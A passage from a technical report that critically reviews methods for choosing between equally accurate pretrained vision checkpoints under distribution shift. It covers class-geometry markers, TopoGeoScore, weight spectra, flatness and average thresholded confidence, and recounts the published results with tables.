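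The threshold in the last step is lenient. If two checkpoints had the same true D_eff and their estimates were independent and equally precise, the gap between the estimates would still exceed the summed standard errors about 16% of the time. Requiring both measures to agree would cut false verdicts to about 1% if their errors were unrelated, but would barely reduce them if the measures always moved together. Using the same class pairs for every candidate would make the comparison more precise, just as testing two classifiers on the same pictures does.

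The standard errors reflect only the random sampling of 100 pairs from the 499,500 possible. They don't measure how strongly the geometry predicts transfer, so even a clear difference between checkpoints can lead to the wrong choice.

### Why compact classes can be a bad sign

The rule favours a high D_eff, but a low D_eff makes the original classes easier to separate. Earlier work used the measure only to judge how easily classes can be separated. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), which defines a similar dimension from anchor points, treats a high value as a sign that the classification problem is hard.

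Both readings can be right because they concern different tasks. When a class's cloud of features gets flatter, the original task gets easier, but a probe that depends on differences within the class has less variation to use. This happened with the losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared.

Ψ_eff is easier to interpret, since a high value is good for both tasks. If a network shrinks every class to a single point, Ψ_eff approaches zero. The classes become separable well before that, so the last part of the shrinking discards information for no benefit.

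Chou and colleagues also connect low D_eff to shortcuts. A network that recognises cows partly by the surrounding grass may be using few features, and using them inefficiently. This is an interpretation, and they leave a rigorous connection between shortcuts and over-compressed classes to future work. None of their experiments tests whether checkpoints with low D_eff rely more on shortcuts than others do.

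A high D_eff is a good sign only in a network that has already learned the original task. Untrained networks also have a very high D_eff but generalise poorly, so comparing D_eff is useful only between checkpoints with similar ID accuracy.

Dimension may not be the only geometric property that worsens. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, reports that networks whose features had adapted very strongly to CIFAR-10 did badly on CIFAR-100, although their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures did not show the same failure. The paper attributes the failure to a larger radius of the CIFAR-100 classes and a closer alignment between class centres and the directions of variation.

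### Simpler measures of the same clouds

Several measures that are easier to compute than D_eff also describe how compact the classes are. They all use the covariance matrix of the feature vectors, whose eigenvalues give the variance along each principal direction.

The participation ratio counts the directions in which a class varies substantially:

D_PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where the λ_i are now the eigenvalues for one class. If a class has variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions, D_PR is 36 / 18, or 2. The calculation ignores where the other classes are, so variation that has nothing to do with separating classes counts as much as variation that does.

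The numerical rank is the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. The class in the example has a rank of 3. Adding ten directions with a variance of 0.01 each would raise the rank to 13 but the participation ratio only to 2.07, so the two measures can differ greatly for a class with many low-variance directions. Researchers became interested in the rank through work on the "tunnel effect", in which layers with low-rank features often gave poor probe accuracy on new data.

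Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier, late in training, to draw all the feature vectors of a class towards their mean. A common measure is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / P

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance between class means, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A smaller NC1 means a stronger collapse. A still simpler measure is the average distance between points of the same class.

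Other methods link neighbouring feature vectors into a graph and score its structure, as *TopoGeoScore* (2026) does.

### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 to find out which measures predict transfer. For each architecture and optimiser, they did 48 training runs, combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. The networks reached over 99% accuracy on the training pictures and between 88% and 95% on the test pictures. The researchers then used linear probes to measure how well the frozen features transferred to CIFAR-100 or, for two architectures, to ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

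The table covers 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and new dataset. For each measure, it gives the lowest and highest correlation with probe accuracy.

| Measure, on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Distance within classes | 0.35 | 0.92 |
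| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |

D_eff and Ψ_eff are the only measures here that never fall below 0.6. The participation ratio is usually as good but fails in two of the 16 cases. ID accuracy has a negative correlation in nine cases and a positive one in seven, so someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't use it. (One sentence on Chou and colleagues' conference poster has the direction backwards and links larger values to failure. The correlations on the same poster are positive.)

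The measures give similar results on the training pictures, so a chooser doesn't strictly need held-out data to compute them.

The sweep is weaker evidence for choosing between tied checkpoints than these correlations suggest. The networks' ID accuracies spanned up to seven points, and the correlations don't adjust for that. For VGG19 trained with ordinary gradient descent, the correlation was −0.96 for ID accuracy and 0.94 for D_eff, so D_eff may have added little information beyond accuracy. The sweep also deliberately included both under-regularised and over-regularised networks, so the geometry may partly reflect the strength of the weight decay. In that case, the geometry could still help someone who doesn't know the training recipes, but it would not help them choose between two runs of the same recipe.

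Chou and colleagues also chose D_eff and Ψ_eff after comparing 18 measures on these networks, which tends to make the chosen measures look better than they are. A fair test would use networks that weren't used to choose them.

### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

They found such networks in PyTorch's torchvision library, which offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures. They took 20 architectures, computed the markers for both sets, and trained linear probes on nine new tasks. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, so the accuracy rule always selects them.

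RegNet_Y 400MF, a small network that needs about 400 million operations per picture, is a typical case. The newer weights score 75.80% on ImageNet, 1.75 points more than the older ones. But D_eff falls from 10.98 to 9.16 and Ψ_eff from 0.933 to 0.914, so the markers favour the older weights. The probes gave these accuracies:

| New task | Older weights | Newer weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
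| Pet breeds | 90.55 | 91.06 | +0.51 |
| Flowers | 84.88 | 76.81 | −8.07 |
| Food | 68.07 | 63.61 | −4.46 |
| Plant and animal species | 34.74 | 27.75 | −6.99 |
| Places | 42.68 | 40.77 | −1.91 |
| Car models | 43.00 | 33.52 | −9.48 |
| Textures | 65.60 | 63.71 | −1.89 |
| Aircraft models | 38.32 | 22.36 | −15.96 |
| Skin lesions | 76.56 | 75.92 | −0.64 |

The markers are right on eight of the nine tasks. The newer weights lose 5.4 points in a simple average of the last column, and about a third of that loss comes from the aircraft task. If R_eff were 1 for both sets, the formula would put N_crit at about 11.8 for the older weights and 10.0 for the newer ones. The newer weights would then need fewer feature dimensions to separate ImageNet's own classes, even though they do worse on nearly all the other tasks.

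The next table lists all the architectures for which the markers were conclusive. Chou and colleagues do not report the average change from older to newer weights, which is calculated here from the published accuracies.

| Architecture | D_eff, older → newer | Ψ_eff, older → newer | Gain on ImageNet | Average change on nine tasks | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V3 Large | 13.07 → 10.06 | 0.956 → 0.924 | 1.23 | −1.6 | 7 |
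| RegNet_X 1.6GF | 11.35 → 9.19 | 0.935 → 0.908 | 2.63 | −6.0 | 8 |
| RegNet_X 16GF | 10.50 → 8.78 | 0.929 → 0.899 | 2.66 | −3.1 | 6 |
| RegNet_X 32GF | 10.15 → 8.81 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 2.39 | −2.9 | 7 |
| RegNet_Y 400MF | 10.98 → 9.16 | 0.933 → 0.914 | 1.75 | −5.4 | 8 |
| RegNet_Y 800MF | 11.27 → 9.42 | 0.937 → 0.913 | 2.41 | −5.1 | 8 |
| RegNet_Y 1.6GF | 11.06 → 8.60 | 0.933 → 0.909 | 2.93 | −6.4 | 8 |
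| RegNet_Y 8GF | 10.32 → 8.61 | 0.926 → 0.903 | 2.34 | −3.4 | 6 |
| RegNet_Y 16GF | 9.87 → 9.29 | 0.923 → 0.906 | 2.47 | −3.4 | 7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.14 → 9.61 | 0.925 → 0.922 | 3.58 | −2.0 | 5 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48 → 9.14 | 0.920 → 0.910 | 3.97 | −2.9 | 7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.56 → 8.86 | 0.956 → 0.928 | 3.43 | −0.3 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 → 6.49 | 0.947 → 0.888 | 2.91 | +2.3 | 4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 → 8.32 | 0.946 → 0.907 | 2.84 | +2.9 | 1 |
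| WideResNet-50-2 | 9.19 → 10.59 | 0.914 → 0.925 | 3.13 | +2.6 | 8 |

The size of the gap in D_eff is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. ViT-L/16 has the largest gap, but choosing between its checkpoints by D_eff gives the wrong answer on average. D_eff is also no use for choosing between architectures. The older MobileNet weights have the highest value in the table, but the older ViT-H/14 weights beat them on all nine tasks.

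Chou and colleagues report that the markers predicted the better checkpoint in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%), while ID accuracy did so in 37.22%. They conclude that the geometry of the original classes predicts transfer more reliably than ID accuracy does.

### Recounting the predictions

The two percentages come from different sets of comparisons. 37.22% is 67 out of 180, and 180 is the total for 20 architectures on nine tasks. No whole number out of 126 gives that percentage. The markers' score excludes the architectures for which they gave no result.

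The count of architectures is also inconsistent. Chou and colleagues describe 15 verdicts, 14 for the older weights and one for the newer, but 15 architectures on nine tasks would make 135 comparisons, and the figure of 126 corresponds to 14 architectures. The table on their poster includes the fifteenth, ResNeXt-101, for which the markers were right on five of nine tasks.

The recount below scores three rules on the same comparisons. Except for the 92, the totals were calculated for this report from the published accuracies. The two checkpoints tie on one task, flowers with ViT-H/14, so no rule gets credit there.

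| Rule | Without ResNeXt-101 | With ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow D_eff and Ψ_eff | 92 of 126 (73.0%) | 97 of 135 (71.9%) |
| Always take the older weights | 85 of 126 (67.5%) | 90 of 135 (66.7%) |
| Take the higher ID accuracy | 40 of 126 (31.7%) | 44 of 135 (32.6%) |

On equal terms, the markers beat the accuracy rule by slightly more than Chou and colleagues report. But the "always older" rule, which needs no computation, does almost as well. It makes the same choices as the markers on every architecture except WideResNet, so the whole difference of seven comparisons comes from that network.

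The gap to oracle supports much the same conclusion. The oracle here picks the checkpoint with the better average over the nine tasks. Across the 15 architectures, choosing by the markers scores an average of 0.3 points below the oracle, always choosing the older weights scores 0.5 below, and choosing by accuracy scores 2.8 below. This is a strong argument against using ImageNet accuracy to choose a network for probing, at least among PyTorch's weights, but a weak argument for computing D_eff, because always choosing the older weights does almost as well.

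The markers may still add something beyond the rule "always choose the older weights." Chou and colleagues chose the markers on CIFAR-10 networks before applying them here, whereas the rule's success is apparent only from these results. The markers also succeed on WideResNet, where the newer weights have the higher D_eff and do better on eight of nine tasks, losing the ninth by only 0.03 points. With only one such case, though, the data can't show whether the markers would identify other exceptions to the rule or were right by chance.

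There are also fewer independent comparisons than there appear to be. Each pair of checkpoints is compared on nine tasks, and eight of the 15 architectures belong to the RegNet family, where the recipe may have changed in much the same way each time. Choosing by the markers gives the checkpoint with the better average for 13 of the 15 architectures, and always choosing the older weights does so for 12.

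The new task may matter as much as the geometry. The newer weights do better on pet breeds, which ImageNet already covers well, for 12 of the 15 architectures, and on places for nine. The older weights do better on food and on skin lesions, for 13 architectures each. A rule that picks the newer weights for pets and places and the older ones for everything else would be right in 102 of the 135 comparisons. That rule was chosen using these same results, so comparing its score with the geometric method's would be unfair. Still, a single verdict for each pair of checkpoints clearly ignores differences between tasks that someone who knows the task could use.

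The simpler markers also do about as well. Prediction accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% across all the single markers and pairs that Chou and colleagues tried, and some did slightly better than the pair D_eff and Ψ_eff. They don't claim to have found the best marker. Small differences between these percentages mean little, because each marker can leave different architectures without a prediction.

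### What the pairs have in common

Every pair with a verdict differs by at least 1.2 points on ImageNet, far more than the 0.3 points or so that count as a tie. The experiment therefore tests whether geometry can outweigh a real lead in accuracy, which is harder than breaking a tie but is also a different task. MobileNet V2, one of the 20 architectures, has two checkpoints only about 0.3 points apart, but it has no verdict. Neither does ResNet-50, which has perhaps the most checkpoints to choose from.

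Someone who gets no verdict from the markers still has to choose a checkpoint. If the 37.22% is indeed 67 of 180, then the accuracy rule was right in 23 of the 45 comparisons without a verdict, about as often as a coin toss. Using the markers where there is a verdict and ID accuracy elsewhere would then be right in 120 of 180 comparisons, or 67%, over all 20 architectures.

For most pairs, the training record might have been enough to choose between the checkpoints. Chou and colleagues list label smoothing, which can hurt transfer, among the typical changes in the newer recipes. The markers may mostly detect this kind of training. If so, they would be most useful for a checkpoint whose developer doesn't document the loss.

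For the three vision transformers, the "older" weights are linear probes on SWAG and the "newer" weights are fine-tuned SWAG models, so each pair differs in whether fine-tuning adapted the features to ImageNet rather than in the version of the training recipe. This is a reasonable test of over-specialisation, and the markers do worst on it, with 12 of 27 predictions right, compared with 85 of 108 on the other 12 architectures.

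Image size may have affected these results. The procedure, as described, uses 224 by 224 pixel images for every network, but PyTorch's fine-tuned ViT-B/16 checkpoint is meant for 384 by 384.

The size of the losses depends on how the probes are trained. All the probes used the same optimiser, a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 epochs, with no tuning for each checkpoint. For car models, the table gives the older RegNet_X 1.6GF weights 53.96% and the newer ones 40.46%, a gap of 13.5 points. The opening diagram of the same poster, apparently for the same two checkpoints, gives 77.38% and 70.83%, a gap of 6.6 points. With carefully trained probes, choosing the wrong weights will probably lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

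### Where the markers stop helping

The markers don't carry over to same-label shift. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on versions of the original pictures with corruptions such as noise, fog and changes in brightness. ID accuracy was the best predictor, though it wasn't reliable in every case, and the geometric patterns differed from one corruption to another. Someone who expects a grainy camera or bad weather, rather than new classes, has no reason to prefer the checkpoint with the higher D_eff.

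The advantage also mostly disappears with full fine-tuning. They trained all the weights for 50 epochs on 6,149 flower pictures or 8,144 car pictures, starting from either the older or the newer checkpoint. Both reached a similar final accuracy. Training sometimes progressed faster at first from the older checkpoint, so the choice may matter for short runs.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the PyTorch result or published a reply to it. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, which reports the same link between compressed classes and poor transfer, appears to be an earlier version of the same study. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that an "effective dimension" strongly predicts accuracy across 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, and also on CIFAR-10.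 But that measure uses no labels, so it can't distinguish variation within a class from differences between classes. The study also compares networks from 13 architecture families, which is a different problem from choosing between two sets of weights for the same architecture.

The markers are most useful to someone who will keep the features frozen, expects classes unlike ImageNet's, and has to choose a checkpoint before labelled pictures of those classes are available. Once they are available, it is safer to train a probe on each candidate and compare the results or, if there are too many candidates to probe, to use a transferability score, which estimates from labelled examples how well a checkpoint will adapt.

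## Other scores that need no data from deployment

*TopoGeoScore*, from May 2026, proposes a score for people who expect noise, bad weather or a new camera but no change in the classes. D_eff and Ψ_eff don't help in this situation. The new score needs only the checkpoints and their original data. Other researchers have tried to judge a checkpoint from its weights alone, or from how sensitive it is to small changes in its weights or inputs. Most of the evidence for these scores comes from candidates with quite different ID accuracies, so it offers little guidance on choosing between checkpoints whose ID accuracies match.

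### Linking neighbours within a class

The method takes 100 original pictures of each class, runs them through a checkpoint and scales every feature vector to length 1. Within each class, it links two pictures if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, with k = 10. The link between pictures i and j has the weight

w_ij = exp(−d_ij² / (σ_i σ_j))

where d_ij is the distance between their feature vectors and σ_i is the distance from i to its k-th nearest neighbour. Dividing by σ_i and σ_j corrects for some parts of a class being denser than others.

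For example, if a class has five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k = 2, the point at 0 has the point at 2 among its two nearest neighbours. But the point at 2 has closer neighbours at 1 and 3, so the points at 0 and 2 are not linked, and the class forms a chain. If the last two points move to 6 and 7, the first three form a triangle and the other two form a separate pair.

The method then measures three properties of each class's graph and combines them across classes.

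- The log-determinant describes the graph as a whole. It is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W is the matrix of link weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each point's total weight. A lower value is supposed to mean a more coherent class with fewer redundant links.
- Ollivier–Ricci curvature describes the neighbourhood of each link. Imagine a random walker at each end who either stays put or steps to a linked point. The curvature is 1 − T/d, where d is the distance between the two ends and T is the average distance one has to move the first walker's probabilities to turn them into the second's. It is high when both ends share neighbours.
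- The third measure looks for fragments and open loops. After filling in every triangle of links, the number of open loops is the number of links, minus points, plus fragments, minus independent filled triangles. The method also tracks how fragments and loops come and go as the linking distance grows, which is called persistent homology.

The table gives the results for the two sets of five points. The curvature calculation assumes that each walker stays put half the time and that every link has length 1.

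| | Points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Points at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant (lower is better) | −0.28 | 1.50 |
| Average curvature (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Fragments | 1 | 2 |
| Open loops | 0 | 0 |

The log-determinant is better for the chain, while the curvature is better for the class that has split in two, because the points within each piece are tightly linked. When the two scores disagree like this, the number of fragments can be used to choose between them. Tighter links don't always improve the log-determinant, though. If every pair of the five points were linked equally strongly, it would be 0.89, worse than for the chain.

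### Turning the measurements into a score

Each measure is standardised across the candidates, by subtracting the candidates' average and dividing by their standard deviation. With T, K and Ω now standing for the standardised log-determinant, curvature and loops-and-fragments measure, the score is

s = w₁T − w₂K + w₃Ω + w₄|T + K| + w₅Ω|T + K|

and the checkpoint with the lowest s wins. A good checkpoint should have a low T and a high K, so |T + K| is large when the two disagree.

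With only two candidates, standardising gives one a score of +1 and the other −1 on every measure where they differ, so a negligible difference counts as much as a huge one.

The five weights can't be negative, and the method learns them without any data from deployment. It makes altered copies of the feature vectors. Some alterations, such as rotation, slight noise and resampling, should preserve the structure of the classes, while others, such as shuffling the labels or the features, should break it. The weights minimise

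average of (s − s₊)² + average of max(0, 0.5 + s − s₋) + 0.001‖w‖²

where s₊ is the score of a copy with its structure preserved and s₋ that of a broken copy. The first term keeps the score stable, and the second penalises any broken copy that doesn't score at least 0.5 worse than the original.

The learned score is only partly stable. Shuffling the labels raised it by 0.63 on average, but resampling the pictures lowered it by 0.29, nearly half as much. When candidates have similar scores, the result could therefore depend on which 100 pictures per class the chooser uses. The score is also trained without OOD accuracies, so only experiments can show whether checkpoints with low scores are more robust.

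### Twenty-one snapshots of one training run

The candidates in the main experiment were 21 snapshots of a ResNet-18, saved ten epochs apart as it was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in much the same way as the original, the rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.945. Selecting by the score gave the most accurate snapshot, at 89.75%. The log-determinant alone had a correlation of −0.913 and also led to a snapshot with 89.75% accuracy, so adding the other measures improved the ranking but not the accuracy of the selected snapshot.

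On CIFAR-10-C, the artificially corrupted version of the test pictures, *TopoGeoScore* reports a correlation of −0.641 over 105 points and a gap to oracle of zero. But these are the same 21 snapshots at five strengths of corruption, not 105 independent models. Each snapshot has one score and five accuracies, which weakens the pooled correlation. The zero gap applies only to the mildest corruptions, where accuracy is highest. The separate results are more informative:

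| Strength of corruption | Correlation, log-determinant | Correlation, learned score | Gap to oracle, either score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.904 | −0.956 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.912 | −0.939 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.921 | −0.940 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −0.934 | −0.925 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.905 | −0.862 | 0.42 |

The gaps are small, and the snapshots selected by the two scores have identical accuracy at every strength, so both scores almost certainly selected the same snapshot. The log-determinant has the stronger correlation at the two highest strengths. This evidence gives little reason to compute anything more complicated.

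The pooling also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. When the researchers trained the weights without the stability term, the reported gap to oracle rose to 22 points, which they took as proof that stability is critical. But the selected accuracy, 70.546%, is exactly the accuracy of the full score's choice at the highest corruption strength. The altered score probably selected the same snapshot from a row with stronger corruption.

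### Why unequal candidates make a score look good

The snapshot selected by curvature alone had only 71.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, more than 18 points below the best. ID accuracy almost perfectly predicts accuracy on test sets collected the way CIFAR-10.1 was, so that snapshot's ID accuracy was probably also far below the best one's. The accuracy rule would then have eliminated it without any geometric measurement.

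Any measure that tracks how far training has progressed would rank such snapshots well. Suppose a score and OOD accuracy each have an absolute correlation of 0.97 with ID accuracy and are otherwise unrelated. Their absolute correlation with each other is still 0.97², or 0.94, about the same as the headline result. The tables in *TopoGeoScore* don't give the ID accuracies of the 21 snapshots or the result of choosing by ID accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the score adds anything to the accuracy rule.

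One experiment does adjust for ID accuracy. It uses OGBN-Arxiv, a network of scientific papers that the model sorts by subject, and the shifted data are papers from later years. The experiment took 21 snapshots from each of two training runs. The correlation between a measure based on loops and accuracy on the later papers fell from +0.94 to +0.37 after adjusting for ID accuracy and the number of epochs. For a measure based on fragments, the correlation went from +0.96 to −0.29. Each was the best measure of its kind after the adjustment, so these figures probably overstate how well such measures do, and neither measure is the learned score.

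The other experiments also test single measures, on very few models. Among five public versions of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, the log-determinant had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, but it had the same correlation with ID accuracy. As printed, the correlations also have the wrong sign. A higher log-determinant went with higher accuracy, the opposite of the relationship the score is based on, and the learned weights can't correct for this because they can't be negative.

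Across five language models trained on MNLI, most measures correlated strongly with the drop in accuracy from MNLI to HANS, but less strongly and sometimes inconsistently with HANS accuracy itself. As with effective robustness, a smaller drop doesn't make a model the better choice if its accuracy was lower to begin with.

### Scores from the weights alone

Someone without the original data can still examine the weights. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, developed scores for this purpose, which their free tool WeightWatcher computes. For a layer whose weights form an N × M matrix W, they take the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW / N. In a trained network, the number of eigenvalues near λ typically falls off as a power of λ:

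density(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The exponent α describes the shape of this tail. A small α means that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, which the theory takes as a sign that the layer has learned patterns at many scales. Values between 2 and 4 are typical of good models, and values far above 6 suggest a poorly trained layer. To score a whole network of L layers, Martin and colleagues also weight each exponent by the size of the layer's largest eigenvalue:

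α̂ = (1/L) Σ α_l log λ_max,l

In four series of image classifiers, a lower α̂ went with higher reported accuracy (rank correlations of 0.89 to 1 in absolute value). This is limited evidence for α̂, because the models within a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper models are usually more accurate. All the accuracies were also measured on in-distribution data.

A comparison of two early OpenAI language models is closer to the problem of choosing between checkpoints. GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better data. Lower weighted scores are meant to indicate better models, yet GPT scores 7.01 and GPT2-small 9.62. The other three averages also rank the two models the wrong way round. The plain exponents are more useful here, since GPT has many unusually large ones.

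The size of the weights can mislead because it doesn't always affect a network's predictions. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. Doubling the weights just before this step leaves the predictions practically the same, but it makes the layer's λ_max four times as large, which changes α̂ but not α.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, tested the two ingredients separately on about 150 small image classifiers. They grouped the networks by depth, so networks in a group differed mainly in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. Within every group, α fell as test accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. The average size of the largest eigenvalue predicted accuracy poorly or in the wrong direction. In one of the contest's two tasks, pooling the groups reversed both trends. This is an example of Simpson's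 paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

For checkpoints of one architecture, α is therefore a better choice than α̂ or the size of the weights. But α predicts test accuracy, which is already known when choosing between tied checkpoints. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) also predicted accuracy, using simple statistics of the weights to rank small image classifiers with an R² above 0.98. Neither result shows that weights can be used to predict which of two equally accurate checkpoints will handle new data better.

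### Flatness and smoothness

Flatness concerns how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly. If L(w) is the loss at weights w, one common measure of its opposite, sharpness, is

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε of length at most r

A shift in the data also shifts the loss landscape. Researchers hope that a checkpoint in a wide valley will still have a low loss after the shift, while one in a narrow valley may end up on the valley's side, where the loss is higher. Yu and colleagues list this flatness among the properties that researchers study when they have no test data.

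This measure of flatness has the same weakness as the size of the weights. Doubling the weights before a batch-normalisation step doesn't change the network's predictions, but it reduces the effect of a weight change of fixed length ε, so the network looks flatter. A fair comparison has to measure ε relative to the size of the weights.

Some of the evidence for flatness comes from averaging weights instead of selecting checkpoints. SWAD, a method that seeks flat minima, averages the weights from many steps of a training run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, with 180 runs on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. The averaged weights reached 62.62% accuracy on the style left out of training, compared with 60.97% for a single snapshot chosen by their own rule. A developer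 could average weights this way, but a hub user usually has only one snapshot per run. The result also doesn't establish that the flatter of two finished checkpoints is more robust.

Smoothness is how stable a model's predictions are under small changes to its inputs. A simple measure is the share of pictures that keep their predicted class after a slight alteration. Accuracy under adversarial attack is a worst-case version, but in Wenzel and colleagues' tests it added little to ID accuracy as a predictor of accuracy under distribution shift. A smooth model can give the same wrong prediction before and after an alteration, so a smoothness score is useful only alongside accuracy.

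### Tests on nearly equal candidates

Liu and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of tie-breaking. They trained networks on all but one of several kinds of pictures and saved 51 snapshots per run. They kept the snapshots within 0.5 points of the run's best ID accuracy, an average of 3.9 per run, and chose among them using two measures of how good their probabilities were on the original data. One is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a snapshot gives to the correct class. The other is calibration error, computed separately for each class.

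Across 360 runs on two datasets, this raised accuracy on the left-out pictures by 0.21 points over taking the snapshot with the highest ID accuracy. The 95% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.50, so the gain may be zero. The predicted probabilities for these pictures improved slightly. Results varied a lot between runs, and the rule lowered accuracy by at least a point in 76 of the full set of 540, which includes the runs used to develop it.

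Liu and colleagues also prove that no source-only rule can always find the more accurate checkpoint. Suppose A and B give different answers for some picture, and the deployment data consist only of that picture. Either answer could be the correct one, and the checkpoint that gives it is the better choice. The original data are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule makes the same choice and is wrong in one of them. Real shifts are less arbitrary, and a source-only score can work if robustness on the original data tends to carry over to the deployment data.

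That assumption can be unreliable even for a score that directly measures performance on unfamiliar domains. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) compared 64 configurations of training settings for each task and kept the 16 with the best ordinary validation accuracy. Zaveri then trained each of these repeatedly, leaving out one source domain at a time, and chose the one with the highest average accuracy on the left-out domains minus the standard deviation. This rule was fixed before it was tested on 14 new domains from wildlife cameras and car interiors. It didn't reliably improve on ordinary validation, gaining 0.10 points on average (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96) and doing better on five domains and worse on nine. The largest gain was 2.7 points and the largest loss 4.3. A hub user couldn't apply the rule to finished weights, because it requires training each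 configuration again.

Better checkpoints often exist. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), choosing snapshots by ID accuracy captured only about 53% of the improvement the best snapshots offered under one kind of shift, and 26% under another. Part of the missing improvement is probably luck, because the best snapshots were chosen using the same data that was used to score them.

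The experiments differ greatly in how closely they matched their candidates:

| Score | Were the candidates matched in ID accuracy? |
|---|---|
| Likelihood and calibration | Yes, to within 0.5 points. No clear gain in OOD accuracy |
| Single measures of loops and fragments | Only by statistical adjustment, which removed most of the correlation |
| Log-determinant and learned TopoGeoScore | No, and the main results have no ID-accuracy baseline |
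| Weight exponent α | No, and the target was ID accuracy |
| Weight averaging for flatness (SWAD) | No, it builds new weights instead of choosing between checkpoints |
| D_eff and Ψ_eff | No, every pair with a verdict differed by at least 1.2 points |

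## Using unlabelled data from deployment

Choosing a checkpoint using scores from the original data alone requires guessing how the deployment data will differ. With unlabelled deployment data, one can run every candidate on the new inputs and estimate its accuracy from its confidence, its rate of agreement with the other candidates, or how evenly its predictions spread over the classes. All these estimates depend on assumptions about the shift between the original and deployment data.

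### What disagreement between candidates establishes

One result needs no assumptions. Two checkpoints can differ in accuracy only because of images that they classify differently. If A and B disagree on a share d of the deployment images, then

|acc(A) − acc(B)| ≤ d

If two candidates disagree on 2% of the unlabelled images, their accuracies on the full set differ by at most two percentage points, whatever the true labels are. Choosing between them may not be worth more work.

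If two checkpoints disagree on 25% of images, the difference in their accuracy could be anything from −25 to +25 points, and unlabelled images can't narrow that range. Suppose A calls 250 of 1,000 scans diseased, B calls the same 250 healthy, and they agree on the rest. If all 250 patients are ill, A is 25 points more accurate, and if none are, B is. The scans, predictions and confidences are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same, however many unlabelled scans are collected. Liu and colleagues' proof about source-only rules works the same way.

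Unlabelled data show how the distribution of inputs has changed, but not how the labels depend on those inputs. A method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled data therefore has to assume a link between something measurable, such as the model's confidence, and whether the model's predictions are correct.

### Average thresholded confidence

A checkpoint's confidence in a prediction is the probability that it gives to the predicted class. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes that the share of predictions above a certain confidence keeps matching the share that are correct. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, give the formulas, which amount to four steps:

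1. Measure the checkpoint's accuracy on labelled source data that it did not train on.
2. Record its confidence in each of those predictions.
3. Find the threshold t that makes the share of source predictions with confidence above t equal to the accuracy.
4. Run the checkpoint on the deployment images. The share with confidence above t is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose checkpoints A and B are both 80% accurate on the source data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold for each checkpoint so that 80% of the source examples exceed it. On 1,000 deployment images, 640 of A's predictions exceed A's threshold and 590 of B's exceed B's. The estimated deployment accuracy is therefore 64% for A and 59% for B, so we would choose A. A line fitted to predict deployment accuracy from source accuracy would give both checkpoints the same estimate.

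Over-confidence is a problem when it appears only on the new data. A checkpoint that is equally over-confident everywhere is not a problem, because its threshold is higher too. The table shows one possible result of labelling the 1,000 images.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, right | 500 | 530 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 140 | 60 |
| Below the threshold, right | 50 | 80 |
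| Below the threshold, wrong | 310 | 330 |
| ATC estimate | 64% | 59% |
| Actual accuracy | 55% | 61% |

B is six points better, although ATC ranks it five points behind. The error in each estimate follows an exact rule:

estimate − accuracy = share that are confident but wrong − share that are unconfident but right

On the source data, the threshold makes the share of confident mistakes equal to the share of unconfident successes, so the two cancel. ATC relies on them still cancelling after the shift. For A they don't, because it makes 140 confident mistakes and has only 50 unconfident successes.

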